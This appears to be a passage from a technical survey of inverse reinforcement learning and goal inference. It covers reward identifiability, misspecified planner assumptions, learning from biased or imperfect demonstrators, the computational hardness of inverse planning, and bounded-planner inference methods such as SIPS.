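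| Walk | −1 for every step | +1 for a step away from A, −3 for a step towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | −5 | −15 |
| One step away, then to A | −7 | −17 |
| To the far end, then back to A | −35 | −45 |
| To an exit at the far end, if there is one | −15 | +15 |

Every walk that ends at A scores 10 less under the new reward. The agent loses on its way back whatever it gains on its way out, so only the difference in potential between the start and A is left. The differences in score between these walks stay the same, so an optimal agent behaves the same under either reward, and so does a Boltzmann-rational one. No recording made in the closed corridor could show whether the agent dislikes walking or enjoys moving away from A.

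The two rewards lead to different behaviour when someone opens an exit at the far end that also ends the task. Under the original reward, the agent should still go to A, for a total of −5 instead of −15. Under the shaped reward, it should turn round and go to the new exit, for a total of +15. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent steps left, towards A, with probability 0.881 under the original reward, and right with the same probability under the shaped one. A robot that had learned the shaped reward by watching the agent before the exit opened would therefore walk the wrong way afterwards.

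The exit matters because it lets a walk end at a place with a different potential. In tasks that never end, the potentials cancel in any layout if the discount factor γ is below 1 and stays the same.

### Which ambiguities matter for later use

Whether an ambiguity in the reward does harm depends on how the reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine which changes to the reward would leave each source of data the same, and whether those changes would also leave each later use unaffected.

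Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for the three planners that most IRL methods assume. These are the optimal planner, the Boltzmann-rational planner and the *maximum-entropy* planner, which maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. To give an intuition for this last planner, they describe a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster as long as the traveller catches every connection. An optimal traveller might take the connections, while someone who expects to slip up may prefer the direct train.

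Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several outcomes, this change can move reward between them while keeping the average the same. It can also assign any reward to events that never happen, such as walking through a wall. Neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the observer learned it, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for use in that environment.

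An optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its goals. If the agent always goes to A, an observer learns that A is best but not whether B is better than C, which matters if A later becomes unavailable. The observer can work out the best policy if the agent sometimes takes each of its equally good actions, but cannot rank the other policies except in trivial environments.

In a new environment the guarantees disappear for all three planners. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward function loses little by the standard of the other. They prove that any given behaviour is compatible with some pairs of reward functions whose distance is 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, once the discount factor changes or the environment responds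 differently to the agent's actions. This holds for a change of any size, even one in a single state.

An example shows how such a small change can matter so much. Suppose that an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability and has a reward of 1 in either case. Rewards of 10,001 for the first room and −9,999 for the second have the same average, so the agent's behaviour can't rule them out. If the odds shift to 51:49 in favour of the first room, the average under these alternative rewards rises from 1 to 201.

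The discount factor works in a similar way. When someone uses a reward shaped for a discount factor γ₁ with a different factor γ₂, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent in effect gets an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time it arrives in s′. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 10,000 in one room, the agent would get an extra 100 for every step it spent there. A smaller gap between the factors does not limit the extra reward, because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

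Few people would believe that such rewards describe anyone's goals, but the theorems are about what can be inferred with certainty from behaviour and a planner alone. A prior that favours modest or simple rewards would make these cases improbable.

### What more environments reveal

Adding the exit to the corridor distinguishes the two reward functions at once. Amin and Singh study an experimenter who can choose how the environment responds to each action and then observe an optimal agent's policy. They show that the experimenter can recover the reward of every state to any desired accuracy, except for its scale and an added constant. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

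The number can be so small because each choice can halve the uncertainty about a state's reward. The experimenter can give the agent a choice between getting a particular state for sure and taking a gamble between its best and worst states. If the agent prefers the sure state to an even gamble, that state's reward lies in the upper half of the range. Ten such choices narrow the reward to about a thousandth of the range. One environment can offer a different choice in every state.

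None of this rules out the zero reward, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. Real experimenters have less control over the world, but Amin and Singh show that if an experimenter can choose only from a fixed list of environments, repeatedly choosing the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

If an agent's choices are partly random, observing it in two environments is usually enough to identify its reward up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for maximum-entropy agents whose rewards depend on the state and action. The two environments must differ in their discount factors or in how they respond to actions, in a way that no change of potential could reproduce. Unlike Amin and Singh's experimenter, this observer can also learn the reward's scale from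 how random the agent's choices are.

All these results assume that the observer has the right planner.

### How wrong can the planner be?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely what it means for an inference to survive a mistake about the planner. Let g be the agent's real planner, R\* its real reward function and f the planner that the observer assumes. The observer sees the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner:

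f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The assumption f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R_H is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* may be. The definition also requires that f can explain any policy that g could produce, and that f would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The results for the three standard planners are:

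| Assumed planner | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any real planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Under the Boltzmann-rational assumption, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. If the agent in the corridor has a β of 0.1 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards a tenth of their real size, but the order of the policies stays the same. If only the best policies matter, the exact probabilities don't have to be right either. The observer needs only the agent's most frequent action in each state, as long as that action is the best one. This condition holds for people who make occasional random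 slips, but not for people who usually choose badly in some situation, as people with a systematic bias often do.

None of the three planners is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a small mistake of this kind to produce a similar reward function, but left the question open. In their 2024 analysis, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, however small the mistake, and at 0.5 two reward functions have almost nothing in common. They found this result surprising for the discount factor in particular, since researchers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily and often can't tell afterwards which one an agent used.

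They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a large error under any planner whose policy varies continuously with the reward. This result is less worrying because its proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. If the penalty for each step in the corridor is 0.001 instead of 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.5005, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.4995. A tiny error in measuring the policy is then enough to mistake one agent for the other. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them.

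Knowing which rewards are likely could also rescue some of the other cases. For instance, if the true reward assigns value to only one kind of event, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it does no harm to them. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate show how to use such knowledge when it is uncertain. Suppose that the true reward belongs to some restricted set with probability 95%, that the learner picks its answer from that set whenever it can, and that the assumed planner is robust within the set. The learner's answer is then equivalent to the true reward with a probability of at least 95%.

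### What the mistakes look like

The theorems show that a wrong planner can lead to a badly wrong reward, but not which errors to expect from ordinary human behaviour. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) works through several examples. In the most detailed one, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can either relax or work, and working lowers her reward by 1. An observer wants to know how much she values finishing the paper.

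A rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains her nothing and slightly lowers the reward. Many people put off things they care about. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight a person gives to a reward or an effort drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose that anything t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full size, that the effort of writing the paper counts as −1, and that Alice gets a reward of 2.5 the day after she writes it. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day the alternative is to get nothing, so she works.

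Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of Alice, who waits until the last possible day to write a paper. One assumed that she acted optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days, this observer was very confident that she didn't think the paper was worth the effort of writing. When she wrote it on the last day, the observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only by treating her as extremely erratic. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care.

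An observer can make similar mistakes about what a person knows or can do. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. If the observer wrongly assumes that a person has an option, the person will seem to be avoiding it.

Checking a model's predictions may not show that it is wrong. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could do better, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring its accuracy below 99%. The wrong model would then be more accurate, but it would predict that the person will keep doing the boring work even after a shortcut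 to the goal appears.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should also predict the details of how someone works. They reply that researchers had similarly expected language models based on grammar to predict text well, but simpler models that ignored sentence structure predicted it better.

Their hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many real and hypothetical circumstances. But most people who know something about addiction would hesitate to conclude that he wants an assistant to offer him cigarettes. More data of the same kind would not correct the theory, because its predictions are already accurate.

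### When a known bias reveals more

An optimal agent that always goes to A never makes the occasional mistakes that could show whether it prefers B or C. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated the extent of this effect. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked their inferences against it.

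A rational agent in their simulations plans by repeatedly updating the value of each state. It assumes that it will take the best action, and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of irrational agent by altering one part of this calculation at a time:

- Boltzmann-rational agents choose noisily instead of always taking the best action.
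- Agents with an illusion of control misjudge how much chance affects the outcome, and optimistic or pessimistic agents misjudge how likely good outcomes are.
- Agents with a prospect bias weigh losses differently from gains and are less sensitive to large amounts.
- Extremal agents care about the best moment of an experience instead of the total.
- Three kinds of short-sighted agent discount the future too steeply, discount it hyperbolically, or plan only a few steps ahead.

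They tested these agents in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the agent's exact planner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The observer was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

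With enough data, every kind of bias except the prospect bias, seven of the eight, had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour did. With 30 steps, moderately strong optimism worked best. But many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result applies to the best version of each bias and not the typical one.

A second test used a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. In one case, the rational agent always detoured round a hole to reach the larger reward, whether or not the smaller one was worth anything. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth something, so only its path showed whether the smaller reward had any value.

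They then simulated a driver merging between two cars. The observer had to work out which of four possible weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The table also includes a second, approximate method that recovered the weights on all the driver's concerns.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of recovered and true weights (1 = same direction) | Reward earned by acting on the recovered weights (1 = best) |
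|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer did no better than guessing at random among the four options. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The approximate method started its search at the true weights, which made the task easier, but it did so at all three planning horizons.

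Chan and colleagues also give a proof that uses a single choice between two actions, one with a positive reward θ and the other with a reward of 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)). With β = 1, this is 0.731 for θ = 1, 0.881 for θ = 2 and 0.953 for θ = 3. An observer who knows the policy and β can therefore calculate θ exactly. The observer needs β because the formula contains only the product βθ.

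The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, inference became much worse, and this mistake mattered far more than which bias the agent had. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted agent went to the nearer reward because it didn't plan far enough ahead to take the other into account. The observer concluded that the nearer reward was worth almost as much as the other.

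A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted but was wrong about how, for instance by assuming a steep discount when the agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. The results probably differ because the two studies consider different sets of candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including the enormous potentials that make small errors matter. Chan and colleagues allowed only 64, all modest in size and confined to three states, which in effect gave their observer a strong and correct prior. It remains open how much a rough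 model of human bias would help an observer with a weaker prior, and Chan and colleagues' experiments included no real people.

### Learning when every demonstrator is imperfect

Another approach is to assume less about how people make mistakes and set a limit on how much those mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several demonstrators at once. For each demonstrator k, the observer states a bound ε_k and keeps only those reward functions r that satisfy

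best achievable reward under r − reward the demonstrator earns under r ≤ ε_k

Requiring all the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 fixes their scale, which keeps the bound meaningful. Each demonstrator gives a set of feasible reward functions, and the observer keeps only the functions that appear in every set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. If the bounds are correct, the overlap always contains the true reward.

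Kim and colleagues prove that the overlap can come close to the set that an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal. This works when the demonstrators are good at different things, because a wrong reward function is ruled out if it makes any one of them look worse than the bound allows. For example, a reward function that made a useful short cut seem pointless would conflict with the behaviour of the one person who knew about it.

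Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved an agent from one place to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. The shortfall shrank from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard maximum-entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes. When the demonstrators knew progressively more portals, up to all 20, the shortfall reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the standard one.

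They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge arithmetic done with five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made errors with the rest. The trained model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The method still depends on assumptions that the observer can't get from behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every bound, and it even gets a perfect score of 0 on the shortfall measure used in the grid. To avoid selecting such a reward, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume is much worse. The observer also has to know how imperfect each demonstrator is, because a bound that is too loose excludes little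 and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

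## When can goals be inferred in a reasonable amount of computation?

Even an observer who assumes the right planner has to compute a likelihood for every candidate goal to apply Bayes' rule. Each likelihood requires planning for that goal, so the total computation is roughly the amount needed to plan for one goal multiplied by the number of candidates, and both can be very large.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tests inference methods on a task with about 10³⁰ states, in which an intruder may attack up to ten servers in various ways. The textbook way to compute Q\* is *value iteration*, which stores a value for every state and keeps updating all the values until they stop changing much. A computer that updated a billion states per second would need about 30 trillion years to update every state once, and it would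 have to repeat the whole process for each of the 20 possible goals.

The number of candidate goals grows exponentially with the number of things an agent can want at once. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He searches the kitchen, finds a sour apple, puts it aside and eats a candy bar instead. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. If he can be a little, fairly or very hungry, and may or may not want something sweet, she has six combinations to consider. Ten separate wants with three levels each would give 59,049 combinations, and twenty would give about 3.5 billion.

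### Why the general problem is hard

Inference stays manageable if the agent pursues one goal at a time. Blokpoel showed this for the three models that Baker and colleagues tested in their mazes in 2009, including those in which the goal could change or include a stop along the way. In these models, each action depends only on the current position and one or two goals. A program can therefore go through the observations in order, updating a small table of probabilities, and a path twice as long takes about twice as much computation.

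This method does not work when an agent pursues several goals at once, because any action may depend on all of them. Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is then *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that works for every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

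The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about goals. The puzzle consists of conditions such as "G1 is true, or G2 is false, or G3 is false", and the task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Blokpoel makes each variable a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each condition an action that the agent takes exactly when the condition holds. An observer who sees the agent take every action can explain this only by finding a combination of goals that solves the puzzle. A fast method for inferring any combination of goals would therefore also solve any 3SAT puzzle quickly. The observer in this proof already knows how each combination of goals affects each action, so the problem would remain hard even if planning took no computation.

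Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) illustrate this kind of growth in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, using a computer that takes a hundredth of a millisecond per operation. For a problem of size 50, a method that needs n² operations finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 357 years. At size 100, the first method takes a tenth of a second and the second takes 4 × 10¹⁷ years.

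NP-hardness is a statement about all possible cases, and the cases that people meet may be easier. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if its explosive growth comes only from certain quantities, so that large problems remain manageable as long as those quantities are small. Formally, some method must solve it in a time of order

f(k) × nᶜ

Here n is the size of the whole problem, k is the quantity that has to stay small, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast. For example, if n is 1,000, a method that needs 2ᵏ × n² operations will need 32 million when k is 5, which a laptop can do in a moment, but about 10²¹ when k is 50.

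In 2013, Blokpoel and colleagues worked out which quantities have this effect in inverse planning. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results:

| Quantities that are small | Is this enough to make inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Goals pursued at once, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Doubt about the best explanation, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Observed actions, available actions, and goals pursued at once | No |
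| Observed actions, available actions, and possible values of each goal | No |

The son's hunger in Blokpoel's example has three possible values, whereas a driver's destination could have thousands. "Doubt" is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable combination of goals. The mother gives a probability of 0.6 to the explanation that her son is a little hungry and wants something sweet, so the doubt is 0.4. Behaviour that points clearly to one explanation can make the computation easier and the conclusion more certain. Blokpoel suggests testing whether people take longer to interpret ambiguous actions, as this result would predict. Watching fewer actions does not make the problem tractable, even though it leaves less to explain.

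Both positive results require each goal to have few possible values, and it is not obvious why goals in everyday life would. Zeppi and Blokpoel examined the proposal that imitation, teaching and social norms make people's goals easier to infer. These practices could make behaviour less ambiguous, or lead people to pursue fewer goals at once. But people who share the same goals may still share a very large number of them, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known social process that would keep the number of possible values for each goal small.

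Kwisthout and van Rooij argue in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that approximating Bayesian inference, as people are often said to do, does not by itself make it tractable. An approximate answer might be nearly as probable as the best one, resemble it, or be likely to be the best one. Without restrictions on the input, most if not all of these kinds of answer are as intractable to find as the exact one.

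Kwisthout and van Rooij illustrate this with sampling. When an observer cannot see some of the circumstances that affect an agent's behaviour, such as whether the son has had lunch, a program can guess them at random many times, find the best explanation for each guess and take a majority vote. If 90% of guesses lead to the same explanation, a vote over five guesses selects it 99% of the time. If only 51% lead to it and the rest lead to a single rival, the same reliability takes about 13,500 guesses. Sampling takes little computation when the hidden circumstances rarely change the answer, each variable has few values, and the connections between variables are mostly local. Kwisthout and van Rooij therefore ask anyone who relies on approximation to say which such conditions hold and to give evidence for them.

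### Planning a few steps at a time

Planning becomes much cheaper to simulate if the observer assumes that the agent does only a little of it. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, model an agent that spends at most B units of search on planning at each step. Simulating it for G goals over T steps has a cost of order

G × B × T

With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 10 steps, this comes to 800 × 100 × 10 = 800,000 units of search. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the amount of search, and the number of states in the environment does not appear in the calculation. This is compatible with the NP-hardness result because G can grow exponentially. For example, if an agent may have or lack each of twenty goals, there are about a million possible combinations, which would raise the total to about a billion units.

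The 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already used a bounded planner. Their agent looks for a plan, gives up after a while, carries out what it has found and then plans again. It searches with a version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm that scores each state s by

f(s) = cost of reaching s + estimated cost of getting from s to the goal

Ordinary A\* always explores the state with the lowest score next. The model instead picks the next state at random, with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the state's score. In most tests γ was 0.1, so a state that looked one step better was about 22,000 times as likely to be explored next. The search budget also varied at random, with an average of 38 states. Such an agent makes recognisable mistakes. In a maze with locked doors, for example, it may use its only key to get closer to a gem and then find that a second door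 blocks the way.

The inference algorithm *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) keeps a collection of hypotheses about an agent, each consisting of a goal, a partial plan for reaching it and a weight.

1. At the start, SIPS draws goals from the prior and gives every hypothesis the same weight and an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, it checks whether each hypothesis's plan covers the current step. It runs the planner only for plans that have run out or did not anticipate the current state.
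3. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. The total weight of the hypotheses that share a goal, as a fraction of all the weight, is the estimated probability of that goal.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.
5. It can then replace some goals with others that the agent now seems close to, or revise a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the observations. This can bring back a goal that SIPS dropped too early.

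Most of the reduction in computation comes from the second step. The observer assumes the agent doesn't have a complete plan in advance, so the observer doesn't need to compute one for every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which used value iteration and assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent. They tested both methods on optimal and suboptimal paths. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and its average running time per step, including preparation.

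| Task | Goals | States | True goal first, SIPS | True goal first, Bayesian IRL | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacking servers | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

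In the tiny taxi world, full planning was faster and more accurate at this point. In the maze and server tasks, Bayesian IRL did no better than chance because its values had not settled after 250,000 updates.

These failures do not show that Boltzmann rationality was a bad assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version of Bayesian IRL that was given all the test paths in advance and concentrated its updates on the states in them. After three quarters of a path, it ranked the true goal first 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, and more often than SIPS did in all four tasks. A real observer could not know the paths in advance, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the few states that matter. The bounded planner finds them by searching outwards from the agent's current state.

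### Coming up with candidate goals

SIPS still needed a list of possible goals, which never had more than 20 entries in these tests. The 2024 study removed the list. Its participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word it was spelling, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people infer goals by completing what they see, as when someone boils a kettle and an observer thinks of tea. In the block game, people don't seem to check hundreds of words after every move. A program can also work by completion, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. It usually completes the most recently built stack, but if the agent has just moved a block out of the way, it may instead look for words that use a block underneath.

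Such guesses can be poor. If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If it then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" still fits the letters, but an agent spelling that word would not have covered the "p". Inverse planning reveals this, unlike simply completing the letters.

The open-ended version of SIPS therefore combines the two. After each action, it proposes N new words and simulates how an agent with each word as its goal would have planned from the start. It weights each word by how well it explains the actions, divided by the probability of proposing it, so that words aren't favoured just because they are likely to be proposed. It also updates the weights of its earlier hypotheses, then samples N hypotheses from the new and earlier ones together, favouring those with higher weights, and merges any duplicates.

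With N = 2, B = 100 and ten actions, simulating the new guesses from the beginning each time takes 11,000 units of search, and updating the old guesses takes at most 1,800 more. Exact inference over 800 words takes 800,000 units, about 60 times that total.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed each of 100 participants eight of 16 scenarios. Participants could add and remove guesses as the stacking went on. The researchers scored the overlap between people's guesses and each method's probabilities from 0 to 1. If one observer gives "fake" and "take" a 50% chance each, and another gives "take" and "make" 50% each, their overlap is one third.

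| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Proposals alone, 2 samples | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning, 2 samples | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning, 50 samples | 0.34 | 0.178 | 0.95 |

Across sample sizes, the combined method had an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 with people's guesses, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Using two samples gave the best match, both to the guesses and to how much they varied from person to person. These differences are small, and even the best version falls short of the 0.44 overlap between two halves of the participants. Comparing types of scenario is more informative. When some obvious completions made no sense as plans, people and the combined method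 were both considerably more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people reason about plans.

A shortcut could give the true word a higher average probability than exact inference did because exact inference is exact only relative to its assumptions about which words are likely and how agents stack blocks. The researchers chose the words and designed the moves, so these assumptions may not fit the test. Results from two samples also varied widely between runs. The probability given to the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218, which was larger than the average itself. With 20 samples, the standard deviation fell to 0.069, but inference took 0.44 seconds per action.

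The shortcut also causes errors in what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call *garden paths*, scenarios where the opening moves suggest the wrong word and later turn out to be preparation for the right one. The proposer completes the visible letters, so wrong words enter the collection early and can easily fill it if it holds only two hypotheses. Exact inference remains much less certain at this stage because it considers every word for which the same moves would make sense. In one scenario, people and the two-sample version still gave considerable weight to "atom" and "custom" at the eighth step because of the misleading start. Versions with more samples tended to avoid such errors because they considered many new words after every action, whereas people held on to their early guesses for longer.

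Letter statistics work only for words. For other tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting similar knowledge about which subgoals go together from language models.

### Working backwards from a snapshot

Sometimes an observer sees only a single moment, such as a person standing near a door in a photograph. The person's earlier path is then unknown, and the observer has to consider every path that could have led there:

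P(snapshot | goal) = Σ P(start) × P(path | start, goal) / length of path

The sum runs over all starting points and all paths to the goal that pass through the observed state. Dividing by the length reflects an assumption that the picture was equally likely to be taken at any step.

An earlier method by Michael Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated an agent from a possible starting point and discarded every path that missed the observed state. It needed more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal, even in a seven-by-seven grid with two entrances. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) got comparable results with ten paths.

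Chandra and colleagues borrowed their solution from computer graphics. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene follows light rays backwards from the camera, because little of the light from the lamps reaches the camera and following all of it would waste most of the program's effort. Chandra and colleagues likewise start at the observed state, so every path they sample passes through it. They simulate the agent forwards from there to the goal. They also extend the path into the past one step at a time, favouring earlier states from which a sensible agent would have moved to the current one. At each step back, a random draw decides whether to stop. The method then adjusts the weight of each path to correct for these choices, so that its estimates are right on average.

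In tasks with a single goal state, the method also reduces the computation spent on planning by planning only for the states that its sampled paths visit and reusing earlier search results.

Chandra and colleagues measured each method's error with ten samples, taking 1,000 samples from their own method as the correct answer. An error of 0 means the correct probabilities and 1 means no overlap with them. In a task with lettered blocks, the older method's error was 0.985 and theirs was 0.358. In a maze with keys, when the agent was not holding one, the older method's error was 0.409 and theirs was 0.108. When they instead took 10,000 samples from the older method as the correct answer, the errors in the same maze task were 0.672 and 0.410, a narrower gap. The new method's inferences also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 people. But it still checks every goal on its list, so its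 running time grows in proportion to the number of goals.

### When the agent does not fit the assumptions

Each of these savings depends on an assumption about the agent. In the tests of SIPS, the same bounded planner that the algorithm assumed had generated the suboptimal paths. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried it on agents that planned differently:

| Agent | True goal first, doors, keys and gems | True goal first, spelling with blocks |
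|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner with the assumed settings | 73% | 87% |
| Bounded planner that gives up sooner | 53% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Performance with real people was encouraging, though there were only five of them. The worst result in these tests was 43%, for block-stacking agents that used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. Some of the decline is probably not due to the wrong assumption, since any observer learns less from agents that behave more randomly.

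Spending more computation on full planning doesn't guarantee a better inference. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people an agent that wanted a red gem behind two doors. It used a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it would need, and so locked itself out. The 18 people whose answers were analysed recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the gem was now out of reach. A bounded-planner model also inferred the goal at that point. A Boltzmann model that planned over the whole maze instead gave the red gem a lower probability and a yellow one, the only gem still reachable without keys, a higher probability. This happened because a fully planning agent that wanted the red gem would have foreseen the problem, so the mistake counted as evidence of a different goal.

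Alanqary and colleagues' model allowed for short-sighted plans and accidental actions, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's across all 16 paths. Simpler models that allowed only for accidental actions matched people slightly better on paths where those were the only mistakes, but much worse when the agent had planned badly.

Unfamiliar goals cause a different kind of failure. In one of the 2024 scenarios, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made "chump" the true word and arranged the moves to suggest "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a significant probability by the tenth step, despite its low prior. Most people did not think of it until the twelfth and last step, which was also when the version of SIPS with two samples first generated it.

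If the proposer has a 2% chance of suggesting such a word each time, two proposals after each of ten actions give the word only a 33% chance of coming up. With 50 proposals per action it is almost certain to come up, but in the block study 50 samples took about twelve times as long as two. Extra samples don't help if the proposer cannot produce the goal, because the planner never tests that goal, however well it would explain the behaviour.

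## How much behaviour must be observed, and how far does a good prior reduce it?

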